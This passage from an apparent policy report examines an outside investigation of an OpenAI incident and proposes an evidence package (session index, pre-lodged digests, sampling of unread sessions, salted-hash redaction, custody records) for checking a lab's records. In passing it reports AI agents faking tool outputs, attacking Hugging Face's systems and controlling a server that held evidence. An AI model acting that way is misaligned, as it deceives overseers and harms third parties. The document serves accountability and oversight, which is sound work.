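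That admission is good evidence for the critics, because it shows that the prospect of future access influenced the report. But the findings on the attack and the faked tool outputs were unflattering to OpenAI. The terms probably limited what the investigators could examine more than they changed what the investigators concluded about it.

The European Commission's Code defines an independent external party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from the developer's control in reaching conclusions. The definition was not written for this case, but it is a useful test. METR seems to have been free to reach its own conclusions, but it relied on OpenAI for data, computing power and permission to publish details, so it would have trouble meeting the requirement of operational independence.

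Illinois's audits would solve only some of these problems. The law gives auditors a right of access, which METR did not have, but the developer still hires the auditor. The audit is also an annual check of the developer's framework, not an investigation of one incident. In a consensus report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue that better safety methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

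Outsiders had one account that OpenAI didn't control, the report Hugging Face published on 29 July. Forlini notes that it included code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems, while OpenAI's report had no code and left out the prompt it had given the agents. A victim's records are a valuable check on the lab's account, but they cover only what happened on the victim's machines.

### An evidence package

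A lab can answer much of the criticism by handing over its records in a form that lets outsiders check how it chose and handled them. The package would have five parts:

| Part | What it contains | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Session index | One line for every session in the affected environment, including those with no transcript | Compare the count with records from the launching system and the model servers |
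| Early digests | A digest of each transcript and of the whole index, lodged with an outside witness before anyone selects records | Recompute the digests from the files received |
| Selection rule | The exact search, who ran it and when, and how many sessions it returned | Rerun the search, and sample the sessions it left out |
| Redaction list | The place, length, type and reason for each removal | Read the original on site |
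| Custody record | Who made, held, converted or passed on each copy, with its digest at each step | Look for unexplained gaps or changes |

The index has to come from the system that launches sessions, so that it also lists sessions whose transcripts are missing. OpenAI's ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators read about 1,300 transcripts. With an index, they could have seen how many sessions they had not received and which models had run in them. A lab may consider this information confidential, as OpenAI did with some quantities in the report, but it can show investigators the index on site without publishing it.

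The timing of the digests is just as important. If a lab selects 50 transcripts and then computes their digests, the digests show only that those 50 have not changed since. If it lodges a digest of the full index before selecting transcripts, it can't later remove a session from the index without the change showing. OpenAI's staff could have done this on 20 July, nine days before they agreed to an outside investigation. If a lab already sends regular tree roots to a witness, investigators can use inclusion proofs to check that its records go back even further.

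Investigators should also read a random sample of the sessions that the selection rule left out. Suppose the index lists 30,000 sessions and a search returns 1,200. If the investigators read 300 of the other 28,800 at random and find nothing relevant, then at 95% confidence, up to about 1% of the unread sessions, or nearly 290, could still be relevant. Reading 3,000 and still finding nothing would lower that limit to about 29. The investigators should draw the random numbers themselves, after the lab has lodged the index, so that the lab can't predict or influence which sessions they will read.

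New York's law has a useful model for the redaction list. A developer that redacts a safety document it has to publish must describe the type of redaction and the justification as far as confidentiality allows, and keep the original text for five years. The rule doesn't cover incident transcripts, but a lab could still apply it to them.

Redaction normally changes a transcript's digest, so a reader could not match the published version to the index. The lab can avoid this by splitting the transcript into pieces, such as one for each message or tool result, before computing the digest. It gives each piece pᵢ a long random value sᵢ and computes

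dᵢ = H(sᵢ ‖ pᵢ), then D = H(d₁ ‖ d₂ ‖ … ‖ dₙ)

The lab records D in the index. To redact the third piece of a four-piece transcript, the lab publishes pieces 1, 2 and 4 with their random values, but only the digest d₃ for piece 3. The reader computes d₁, d₂ and d₄, combines them with d₃, and checks that the result is D. Without the random value s₃, the reader can't test guesses about the missing text. If a court later orders the lab to disclose that text, the lab hands over p₃ and s₃, and the court can confirm that p₃ is the original piece.

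Custody is easiest to record as it happens. A custody record would list the source, time, filter and digest of each copy that OpenAI made of the message board, and the people who had access to it. Converting a file to another format changes its digest, so staff have to keep the original and record which program they used. The record should also show who could alter each copy, because a file that sat for a week on a server the agents controlled is weaker evidence than one in a locked store.

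A lab could supply all of this and still restrict an investigation by limiting the dates or questions it covers. The lab can reduce this problem by agreeing on terms with outside investigators before an incident, including that the investigators choose the dates and can publish a list of requests the lab refused. The list would show readers how the investigation was limited, even when the lab had a good reason to refuse.

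The terms should also cover access to the model. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up secure programmes that give access to the model version and software used in the incident, either on site or through a restricted connection with technical support. OpenAI encrypted its research model, which suggests it still has the weights. It could therefore let investigators run controlled tests on an isolated machine without returning the model to its own researchers.
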